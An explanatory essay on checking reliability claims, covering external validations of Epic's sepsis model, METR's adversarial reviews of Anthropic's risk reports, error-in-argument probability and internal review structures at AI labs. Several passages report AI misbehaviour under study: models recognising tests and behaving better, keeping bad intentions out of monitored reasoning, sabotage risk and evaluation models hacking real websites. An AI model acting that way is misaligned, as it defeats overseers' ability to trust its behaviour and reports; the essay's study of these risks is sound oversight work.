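Epic Systems makes hospital software for keeping patients' records. The software includes a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers including Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published an external validation, a test of the model on data from a setting its developer hadn't used. The test covered about 38,500 stays at the university's hospital.

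They again used the AUROC to measure discrimination, which is how well the model ranks patients by risk. Here the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so guessing still gets 0.5. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63.

At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model flagged about 7,000 hospital stays, and only about 840 of those patients had sepsis. About 12% of its warnings were right, which is a separate measure from its AUROC of 0.63, and staff would have had to examine roughly eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model missed about 1,700 other patients with sepsis.

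Epic replied that the analysis had ignored the tuning hospitals must do before using the model. It also said that the hospital had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give fewer false alarms. Epic denied that its model was secret, saying customers could see the full formula. The reply appears in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

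The point about the threshold applies to the false alarms but not to the AUROC of 0.63, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. Refitting the model to the hospital's own patients could change the AUROC. But Michigan's result wasn't unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies of the sepsis model and got an AUROC of 0.65.

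Much of the gap came from what each side counted as a correct prediction. Singh said that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores that came after a clinician intervened. The disagreement was over whether Epic's definition was useful to hospitals. Singh said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong.

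In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed how much timing matters. Using 77,582 stays at the same hospital, they kept the model and the definition of sepsis fixed and changed only the period from which they counted scores. When they counted every score up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also left out scores from after clinicians had begun tests or treatment that suggested they suspected sepsis.

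The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score after a doctor had started treatment. Such a score looks like a good prediction in the data but gives the doctor no new information. Earlier scores also rest on fewer laboratory results, so some of the drop may be because early prediction is harder. Either way, a hospital buying the model for early warnings would care most about the 0.47 figure.

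### When Epic's figures held up

Epic released a revised sepsis prediction model in 2022 and reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for that model, based on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The lowest figure was just below Epic's range, and two were above it. The original model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 in the same health systems. Wong and Singh worked on both this study and the critical 2021 study, which makes the agreement with Epic more convincing.

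This supports Epic's claim for versions that hospitals have tuned to their own patients, as all four had. It doesn't show that the model is accurate enough to be useful. At a threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases tested, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. With predictions limited to the next 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case.

Wong and colleagues also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count wasn't available. They left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the remaining cases there means catching about 42% of the total.

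Epic's model for predicting which patients will need to return to hospital also came close to its advertised performance. The same meta-analysis combined five studies of the model and found an AUROC of 0.70, compared with Epic's figure of 0.73.

The revised model's score still depends on the definition of sepsis, so a developer could truthfully report different scores for the same predictions. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained version on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system. The same predictions scored 0.94 with the definition behind US hospital quality reports, 0.89 with the one Epic had trained the model on, and 0.85 with one designed for public health monitoring.

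The unit of measurement can matter even more. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's general version, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays in three hospitals near Boston. They first gave each patient one score, taking the highest from the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients who didn't develop it, from the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86. When they instead tested, hour by hour, whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUROC fell to 0.62 and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24.

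The 0.86 fits Epic's claim, but the 0.62 is closer to what a nurse needs to know when an alert appears. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the one-score method overstates the model's accuracy because the researcher has to know when sepsis began before choosing which score to count. The hourly method also involves arbitrary choices, such as the eight-hour limit. Wong and colleagues used a different method to score individual predictions and got 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour period, so 0.62 shouldn't be assumed to apply to every hospital.

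A hospital can measure the model's accuracy on its own patients before relying on it. Both Mass General Brigham and the Boston-area hospitals recorded the model's scores without showing them to staff. Hiding the scores also keeps alerts from influencing the results, because an alert can lead a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that researchers later use to decide who had sepsis.

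## Challenging the argument behind a claim of low risk

Reviewers can check a test score by repeating the test, but they can't check every claim this way. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic called the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low". It worried that a model able to do research independently could speed up technology enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or could use new technology to pursue dangerous goals of its own. No test measures the probability of such a catastrophe. Anthropic based its conclusion on test results, a staff survey and several assumptions about Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. A reviewer has to check whether this evidence and these assumptions together support the conclusion.

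A claim of low risk calls for adversarial review, in which the reviewer looks for the strongest reasons the claim may be wrong or unsupported. The reviewer lists the claims on which the conclusion depends and matches each one to its evidence. The reviewer then looks for routes to failure that the developer left out and for things people would observe if the claim were false. Finally, the reviewer grades each objection by whether it would change the conclusion. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) is a good example.

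### Listing the claims and their evidence

Anthropic's argument is short. Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher at the company, so it was far from automating AI research. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as robotics and energy. Since the model could not fully automate research, the risk was very low. Written out as a list, the argument has two steps with no evidence behind them:

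| Step in the argument | Anthropic's evidence | METR's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot do an entry-level researcher's job | Mainly a survey of 16 staff | The answers allow for a chance of almost 50% |
| AI research gives early warning of automation in other fields | None in this section | Probably right, but Anthropic should argue for it |
| Without full automation, the risk is low | None in this section | Partial automation could also speed up AI progress dramatically |

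For the first step, Anthropic listed five sources of evidence, but its conclusion rested mainly on one of them, the survey. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set of research tests. On another set it scored 0.613, which doesn't prove that it matched an entry-level researcher, but only a score below 0.6 would have ruled that out. It solved about 21 of 45 hard coding problems. Anthropic thought that progress between models had been fairly steady, but had low confidence in that estimate.

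### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether, within three months and with better scaffolding and tools, Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer they could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% would choose the same answer as someone who put it at one in a million, so even if all 16 had chosen it, the survey couldn't have shown that the chance was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

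The survey wasn't unanimous at first. Three people answered that a replacement was likely and two that it was already possible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic messaged these five people directly and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may be true, but if several people misread the question, some of the other 11 may have misread it too. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so its corrections could only make the model look safer. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to suspect strong pressure, but it thought employees might find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form.

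One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but counted the reply as a negative. The Risk Report then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although only 15 of the 16 had put the chance below 50%, and four of those had done so only after the follow-up.

The wording also suggested which result was expected. The title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and an opening line said the answers would help in "ruling out or in ASL-4", a safety level that calls for stricter precautions. The heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so staff who did expect them had to contradict the heading. METR rated the framing a minor issue, which seems fair, because the missing low option would have made the survey inconclusive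 even with neutral wording.

METR also doubted that staff could judge the model accurately. Earlier trials METR had run on how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's own estimates, especially for models they had not used for long. The sample of 16 was also small. If one in ten researchers at Anthropic had found a way of working that brought the model close to replacing a colleague, a random sample of that size would miss all of them about 19% of the time.

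### The route Anthropic left out

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it. METR describes a company where AI does the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people only choose the overall direction. AI progress there could be much faster than today and bring many of the dangers Anthropic associates with full automation.

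A reviewer can often find such gaps by comparing the harm the developer fears with the capability its evidence rules out. Later in the same section, Anthropic defined the dangerous capability as being able to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. It judged that its models didn't have this capability, but its argument had dealt only with full automation.

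The staff survey contained some evidence about acceleration. Respondents estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. These estimates show that Anthropic needed to discuss acceleration, though they don't show that AI progress had doubled in speed, since people may misjudge their own productivity and progress also depends on computing power. By July 2026, Anthropic was judging its models against a threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration", though METR's objection may not have been the reason.

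### What people would see if the claim were false

Evidence is only useful if it would probably look different when the claim is false. The survey does badly by this standard, since well-informed staff would have given the same answer whether the chance was 0.1% or 40%.

METR relied on better evidence from outside the Risk Report. If Opus 4.6 could automate research in an important field, some customers would probably have noticed in the months after its release, and METR's own tests should have shown signs of it. Those tests suggested that the model could not, and METR knew of no credible public reports of such automation.

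Much of that evidence arrived after the release, which is a serious drawback. Months of uneventful public use can't help a company decide whether to release a model, and they provide no evidence about models the company uses only internally. Customers could also miss an ability that appears only with expensive scaffolding.

A developer can make its argument easier to test by stating in advance what would prove it wrong. Otherwise, the developer can explain away each incident of misbehaviour. In its March 2026 review, METR asked Anthropic to say which long tasks a model would have to do to carry out sabotage, ideally in a testable form. METR also noted that Anthropic had not said what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would count against its claim that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals.

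### Grading the objections

METR sorts its objections into problems with the reasoning and problems with how the developer presents its evidence. It then gives each one of three grades:

- A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion.
- A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim, but METR doesn't think it affects the main conclusion.
- A critical issue is likely to affect the main conclusion.

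METR found several significant issues, but no critical ones, in the Risk Report's section on automated research. It agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the risk was very low, but was uncertain whether the model's inability to fully automate research was enough to establish that the risk was very low. It judged Anthropic's conclusion to be right but the report's evidence for it inadequate.

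The grades don't show how much METR's conclusion depended on outside evidence. METR writes that, without that evidence, it would have asked for much more information and might have graded some issues as critical. Relying on the Risk Report alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. A reader who sees "no critical issues" could easily think that the argument itself was sound. It would be clearer to grade each objection twice, once using only the developer's evidence and once using everything the reviewer knows.

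Reviewers should also check that developers who accept an objection change their conclusions where necessary. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points in its August report but kept its conclusions.

### What Anthropic agreed to change

METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey by making clear that one respondent had never directly answered the question and by describing the scaffolding improvements as "modest", as the survey had. Leaving out "modest" had made the result sound stronger, because staff had not been asked about large improvements.

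METR expected these changes, so it removed one significant and one minor issue from its updated review. The changes would make the Risk Report more accurate but add no evidence that the risk was low. The objections about the 50% option, partial automation and other fields remained. METR recommends that readers use its original review, which shows the problems as it first found them.

Anthropic had also shared private material with METR, including examples of the model's mistakes and details of how staff used it. METR found this helpful but still needed the outside evidence. For future reports, METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording, and measurements that might reveal acceleration early, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency.

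### How the earlier reviews compare

METR had already reviewed two Anthropic reports on sabotage, the risk that a model acting on its own could help to bring about a later catastrophe. Its views of the evidence differed:

| METR's review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Agreed, based on the evidence in the report |
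| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Agreed, but would have been less confident without weeks of uneventful public use |
| May 2026 | Risk from automated research by Opus 4.6 is very low | Agreed, but only because of evidence from outside the report |

Better models probably explain part of the difference. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes, so it was easy to argue that it couldn't carry out a complex plot. That argument was harder to make for Opus 4.6. But the May review covered a different risk, so the three verdicts don't show a clear trend.

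METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) shows why a reviewer should question a developer's written answers. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had completed only one interview by publication and found no substantial inconsistencies.

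Anthropic had also cited how easily malicious instructions could trick Opus 4 as a sign that the model couldn't handle complex tasks. METR saw almost no connection between the two; a capable employee, for example, can still fall for a scam email.

Anthropic improved its argument during both reviews. An earlier draft of METR's October review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new. In March, METR removed six minor and two significant issues in response to Anthropic's revisions.

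In the March review, METR marks where private information from Anthropic led it to drop an objection, so readers know when they have to take its word. In one case, Anthropic admitted to METR that an experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably less capable of such sabotage than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained unnoticed mistakes. METR was right to respond this way, because even an error that makes a developer's model look more dangerous is evidence about how carefully the developer checks its work.

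METR's two main objections in March were that Opus 4.6 might recognise tests and behave better in them, and that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

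### Advice before the results

A reviewer can help more by seeing the method before the developer has its final results. In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know whether someone could retrain it to be dangerous. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to do so itself, by training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The company concluded that the retrained model stayed below "High", a danger threshold in its safety framework.

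METR (2025) and other outsiders reviewed the method before the final experiments. They read an early draft with preliminary results from another model, saw what was in the training data and examined transcripts. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of the urgent ones and part of the sixth.

Some of the advice concerned ProtocolQA, a biology test on which OpenAI's conclusion might depend. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. METR asked for extra checks on the test and for training data that resembled it more closely. Because the paper was not yet finished, OpenAI could still fix these weaknesses. It corrected a version of the test that had overestimated performance, reran every model, and added laboratory protocols with deliberate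 errors to the training data.

Anthropic's survey would also have benefited from earlier review. Adding a "less than 1%" option would have taken almost no effort, but METR saw the questions only after staff had answered them.

The recommendation that OpenAI hadn't finished carrying out was to publish clear criteria for "High". OpenAI first replied that it used a "holistic process". It later said it had registered internal thresholds in advance, but it didn't share them with METR. Outsiders therefore can't tell which results would have led OpenAI to a different conclusion.

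OpenAI also kept the review narrow. It wanted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. Its definition of an attacker left out a worrying case, in which a well-funded biology company retrains the model for legitimate work and publishes the result for others to build on. METR could point out this gap but couldn't investigate it.

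OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company chose a method review because few outsiders have the equipment and expertise to run such large experiments. That is a good reason, but METR didn't repeat the experiments, so its review supports the method more than the result.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

An argument can survive a thorough review and still contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. When experts calculate the chance of a catastrophe, their answer holds only if their argument is sound. The total risk, T, is

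$$T = r(1-f) + sf$$

where r is the risk that the experts calculated, f is the chance that their argument fails, and s is the risk of catastrophe if it does. Suppose a developer claims a risk of 1 in 100,000. If there is a 1% chance that the argument fails, and a 1 in 100 risk of catastrophe if it does, the total is

$$0.00001 \times 0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 0.00011$$

or about 1 in 9,100. That is 11 times the claimed risk, and about 91% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The adjustment matters only when the claimed risk is very low. If the developer had claimed a risk of 10%, a 1% chance of a flawed argument would leave the total between 9.9% and 10.9%, however dangerous the model was.

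Ord and colleagues divide the possible mistakes in an argument into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the theory of his day didn't include radioactive heating. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. A Mars spacecraft was lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

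METR objects to the theory, the model and the calculation in Anthropic's argument. The theory assumes that AI research gives early warning for other fields, the model wrongly ignores partial automation, and the calculation mistakenly counts a non-answer as a negative.

Such mistakes are common even in careful work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results, though most came from rounding and copying.

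Long arguments are especially likely to contain an error. Before an American particle collider began operating, physicists put the risk that it would destroy the Earth through a chain reaction of "strange matter" below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk they calculated. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in the argument. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than 1 in a trillion per year, so finding a flaw doesn't necessarily mean that the danger is greater.

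AI risk reports are too new to have a known error rate, but at least one of their premises has already proved wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic called the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and listed automatic filters among its protections. In August it disclosed that the filters had not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had used those platforms for about 133 million exchanges. The February argument therefore assumed better protection than Anthropic had, though this doesn't show that anyone came close to making a weapon. METR hadn't reviewed that part of the report.

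### Are the added numbers just guesses?

The obvious objection to the formula is that nobody knows either of the numbers it adds. Changing them changes the total enormously, even when the developer's claim stays at 1 in 100,000:

| Chance that the argument fails | Risk if it fails: 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 9,200 |
| 1% | 1 in 990 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 50,000 |
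| 0.1% | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 91,000 |

The objection is right that 1 in 9,100 is not a measurement, and a reviewer shouldn't publish it as one. But the objection doesn't support the developer's figure either. For 1 in 100,000 to be about right, the product of the two extra numbers must be much less than 1 in 100,000. A developer who leaves them out is assuming that product is zero, which is also a guess, and a worse one than any in the table.

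The formula is more useful when the reviewer works backwards from an acceptable risk. Ord and colleagues do this for the Large Hadron Collider, a European particle accelerator. Suppose society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive. Even if only 1 in 10,000 such safety arguments had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be too bold to assume this without a substantial further argument. A reviewer can likewise ask an AI developer why the risk would still be low if its main argument failed.

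The method can also show that a calculation is less impressive than it sounds. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies the point to courts, reports that a physicist who had co-written a safety analysis for the collider once spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. When the calculated probability is that low, nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether the argument behind it is sound.

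Critics could abuse the formula by giving any disaster they can imagine a 1% chance. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more likely to do so than not dropping it. Likewise, a reviewer who adds a probability when assessing an AI risk should be able to give a basis for it, such as a weak step in the argument or the error rate of similar arguments, and should describe how the catastrophe could happen.

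Other evidence can support a claim of low risk even when the developer's argument for it fails. METR found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's argument but still agreed with its conclusion, because METR's own tests and months of public use were separate reasons to think that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research.

Anthropic's phrase "very low" makes any such calculation difficult, since it could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The company wrote that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood, but it could still state the highest risk it would call very low. A reviewer would then know how strong the argument needs to be, because a weakness that hardly matters at 1 in 100 could be decisive at 1 in a million.

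A second argument can greatly reduce the chance of error if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. In the earlier example, this would bring the total risk back down to about 1 in 91,000. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team assess the risk and another argue that the danger is real, with the teams repeatedly criticising each other's work. They think such methods could often make errors several orders of magnitude less likely, but that is optimistic for AI, where the arguments often share assumptions. For example, a model that recognises tests, and has learned not to mention this in its reasoning, could defeat both the behavioural tests and the monitors that read its reasoning.

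## Review by a developer's own analysts

A company can have its own staff argue that its models are more dangerous than it claims. Anthropic has an Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose members look for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments. Internal reviewers see far more than outsiders do, but their employer controls their pay, workload and promotion.

### What insiders see and what holds them back

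Internal reviewers can read material withheld from the public. Anthropic removed passages from its public risk report on Claude Mythos Preview because they might help someone misuse a model or reveal commercial secrets, but it let the Stress-Testing team read them. Internal reviewers can also start work while a model is in training, when a bad test is easier to fix. If a colleague's answer looks wrong, they can check the records or ask again. METR, by contrast, had to accept many of Anthropic's answers in 2025 without verifying them.

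A developer's access to its own test records helps only if someone reviews them. Mowshowitz points out that in one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to search its past tests.

Internal reviewers also have reasons to be lenient about a claim. Many hold shares in the company, which Anthropic doesn't allow its outside evaluators to do. Reviewers may have friends on the team that made the claim, and delaying a launch may annoy the people who decide on promotions. People who joined a company because they believe in its mission may find it hard to think badly of its models. A release date adds to the pressure, since an objection two days before launch causes much more trouble than the same objection two months earlier.

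### Effective challenge in American banks

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much they could lose. In April 2011, US regulators told banks in guidance numbered SR 11-7 to subject these models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could get a model changed. These people needed an incentive to be critical, which would be stronger if they were separate from the model's builders and their pay was well designed. They also needed the technical competence to find mistakes and enough influence for the bank to act on them.

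Regulators replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge, with similar conditions. Challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". In a bank that follows the guidance, a review goes roughly like this:

1. The bank lists its models and decides how closely to review each one, based on its complexity, its purpose and how much depends on it.
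2. The builders write down the model's purpose, assumptions, data and test results.
3. Validators examine the design and compare the model's outputs with what actually happened. They normally finish before the bank first uses the model. If the bank can't wait, it warns users about the model's limitations and restricts or closely monitors its use.
4. The validators record errors and recommend changes. The bank keeps track of each recommendation, the response to it and any exceptions.
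5. The bank keeps monitoring the model and adjusts or rebuilds it if it gets worse.
6. Internal auditors check whether this process is rigorous, without repeating the validators' work.

An AI developer could put a reliability claim through the same steps. The reviewers' standing is probably the hardest part to copy, because executives have to accept that a reviewer may stop them from doing what they want. Competent reviewers achieve little without that standing, as NASA found when its engineers thought the Space Shuttle was much riskier than its managers did.

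The new guidance sets no enforceable standards. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, so a developer can't claim that bank regulators endorse this method for a model like ChatGPT.

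The guidance also states that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank organises its risk management. That is true of any single review, but outsiders can find out who a reviewer reports to much more easily than they can judge the review's rigour.

### Three lines of defence

Many banks and other large companies divide risk management into three lines of defence. Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, explained how AI companies could do the same in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). Applied to an accuracy claim, the arrangement might look like this:

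| Line | Who does the work | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| First | Research and product teams | Run the test, write the claim and take responsibility for mistakes |
| Second | Risk, compliance and safety specialists | Set rules for testing, check the claim and object if the evidence is weak |
| Third | Internal auditors | Check a sample of past claims to see whether the specialists objected and whether anyone responded |

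The auditors report to the board of directors, which makes it harder for the chief executive to suppress their findings. Schuett argues that the three lines could reveal risks that nobody is managing, make risk management more effective and help the board oversee executives.

These benefits are plausible, but the arrangement doesn't guarantee them. Many banks had three lines before the 2008 financial crisis and still took ruinous risks. If each line assumes another has read the test transcripts, nobody reads them. All three may also rely on the same faulty data.

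Mowshowitz reports that Elon Musk has said his company xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. That leaves only the first line, the people building the models. Mowshowitz agrees that they should feel responsible for safety, but thinks a company needs a safety department too.

### Anthropic's published reviews

In October 2025, Anthropic published an internal critique of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which had put the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 at very low but not negligible. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed the report for the Stress-Testing team, and METR reviewed it from outside.

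In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an Anthropic speaker says the internal review team had all the information that the report's authors had, checked their facts and analyzed many of the results itself. It objected to some of the framing but, like METR, agreed with the conclusion. Both teams could read the redacted passages, and Anthropic (2025) asked them to judge whether the redactions were reasonable.

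The exercise led Anthropic to revise its account of how sabotage might happen. Anthropic also changed its training to make the models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. Bowman and colleagues didn't accept every criticism, and thought more time could have resolved some disagreements, but they published without waiting for a consensus. They were right to, because the report's evidence was already two months old and readers learn more from a report and two critiques than from a text that everyone has negotiated.

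The internal and external reviews were not fully independent of each other. METR received a draft of the internal review while working on its own (METR, 2025), and another when it reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Such a draft shows an outsider where employees have doubts, but may also lead the outsider to overlook whatever the employees overlooked. METR could reduce this risk by writing down its first conclusions before reading the draft.

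How much an internal endorsement is worth depends on how likely the reviewers are to reject a bad report. Suppose that one in ten of a company's risk reports reaches an unsound conclusion, and that the reviewers endorse all the sound ones. If they reject 80% of the unsound reports, the share of endorsed reports that are unsound is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2} \approx 2.2\%$$

If loyalty and deadlines lead reviewers to reject only 20% of the unsound reports, 8.2% of the reports they approve will be unsound, barely better than the original 10%. Readers can't tell how strict the reviewers are unless the company also publishes how often they reject reports.

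Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included a review by Claude. According to Mowshowitz, who shares the concern, Claude's review warned that a company that knows what it will measure may end up training its models to do well on those measures. A model can read a 186-page report quickly, but Anthropic also trained this reviewer, which may share blind spots with the closely related models the report covers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, could have requested an external review of the report but didn't.

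### Who can overrule the reviewers

OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff. Under the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, the group reviewed test results and safeguards and made recommendations. Executives made the decisions, and a committee of the board oversaw them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) recommends that OpenAI's leaders lose their power to override the group. A smaller change would also help. OpenAI could require executives to give the board written reasons for each override, and could publish the number of overrides.

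Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework made corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council responsible for approving the company's response to a dangerous capability. The company has since extended the framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and models it uses internally. But the Future of Life Institute finds it unclear which internal body, if any, could halt a release without executives' agreement.

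Reviewers may also report to someone who wants the model released. When Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left the company, Mia Glaese took on leadership of both research and safety, WIRED reports. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that safety work needed an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. He has a point, because reviewers who are brought in late can change very little. But someone who leads both research and safety has to weigh safety objections against the progress of their own research. OpenAI could keep the combined team and add internal auditors who report to the board.

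Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says that the leaders responsible for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. An outside reviewer should ask who compares the risks across these areas and whether that person can stop a launch.

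### Unanswered objections and moving thresholds

A company can record an objection and then ignore it. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic did this in its August report. To prevent this, a company can assign each objection to a named person with a deadline, and require a written reason if that person rejects it.

A company can also change the standard by which it judges its models. In the August report, Anthropic rewrote its risk thresholds. Mowshowitz thinks the new wording for automated AI research is fine, but he worries about the wording for novel biological weapons. That wording covers only whether a model could "substitute for the scarce human expertise", which leaves out other ways a model might help. He accepts that a company may relax a rule when it has good evidence, but thinks it should need much stronger reasons than it does now, especially when a model is about to cross the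 threshold.

The Future of Life Institute's panel reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. A company with good reason to change a threshold can still judge the current model by the old one, publish that result and apply the new threshold only to later models.

### David Robinson's resignation

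David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he called its culture "broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays his main arguments from TechCrunch. He wrote that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the models become more capable. He gave the Hugging Face hack as an example. He wanted AI companies to plan as carefully as nuclear plants and busy airports do, and wrote that he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe.

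Robinson didn't blame his colleagues, whom he called smart and hard-working (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wondered whether he should have stayed to fight for changes, but wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had time to consider any. He concluded that stronger incentives for safety had to come from outside the company.

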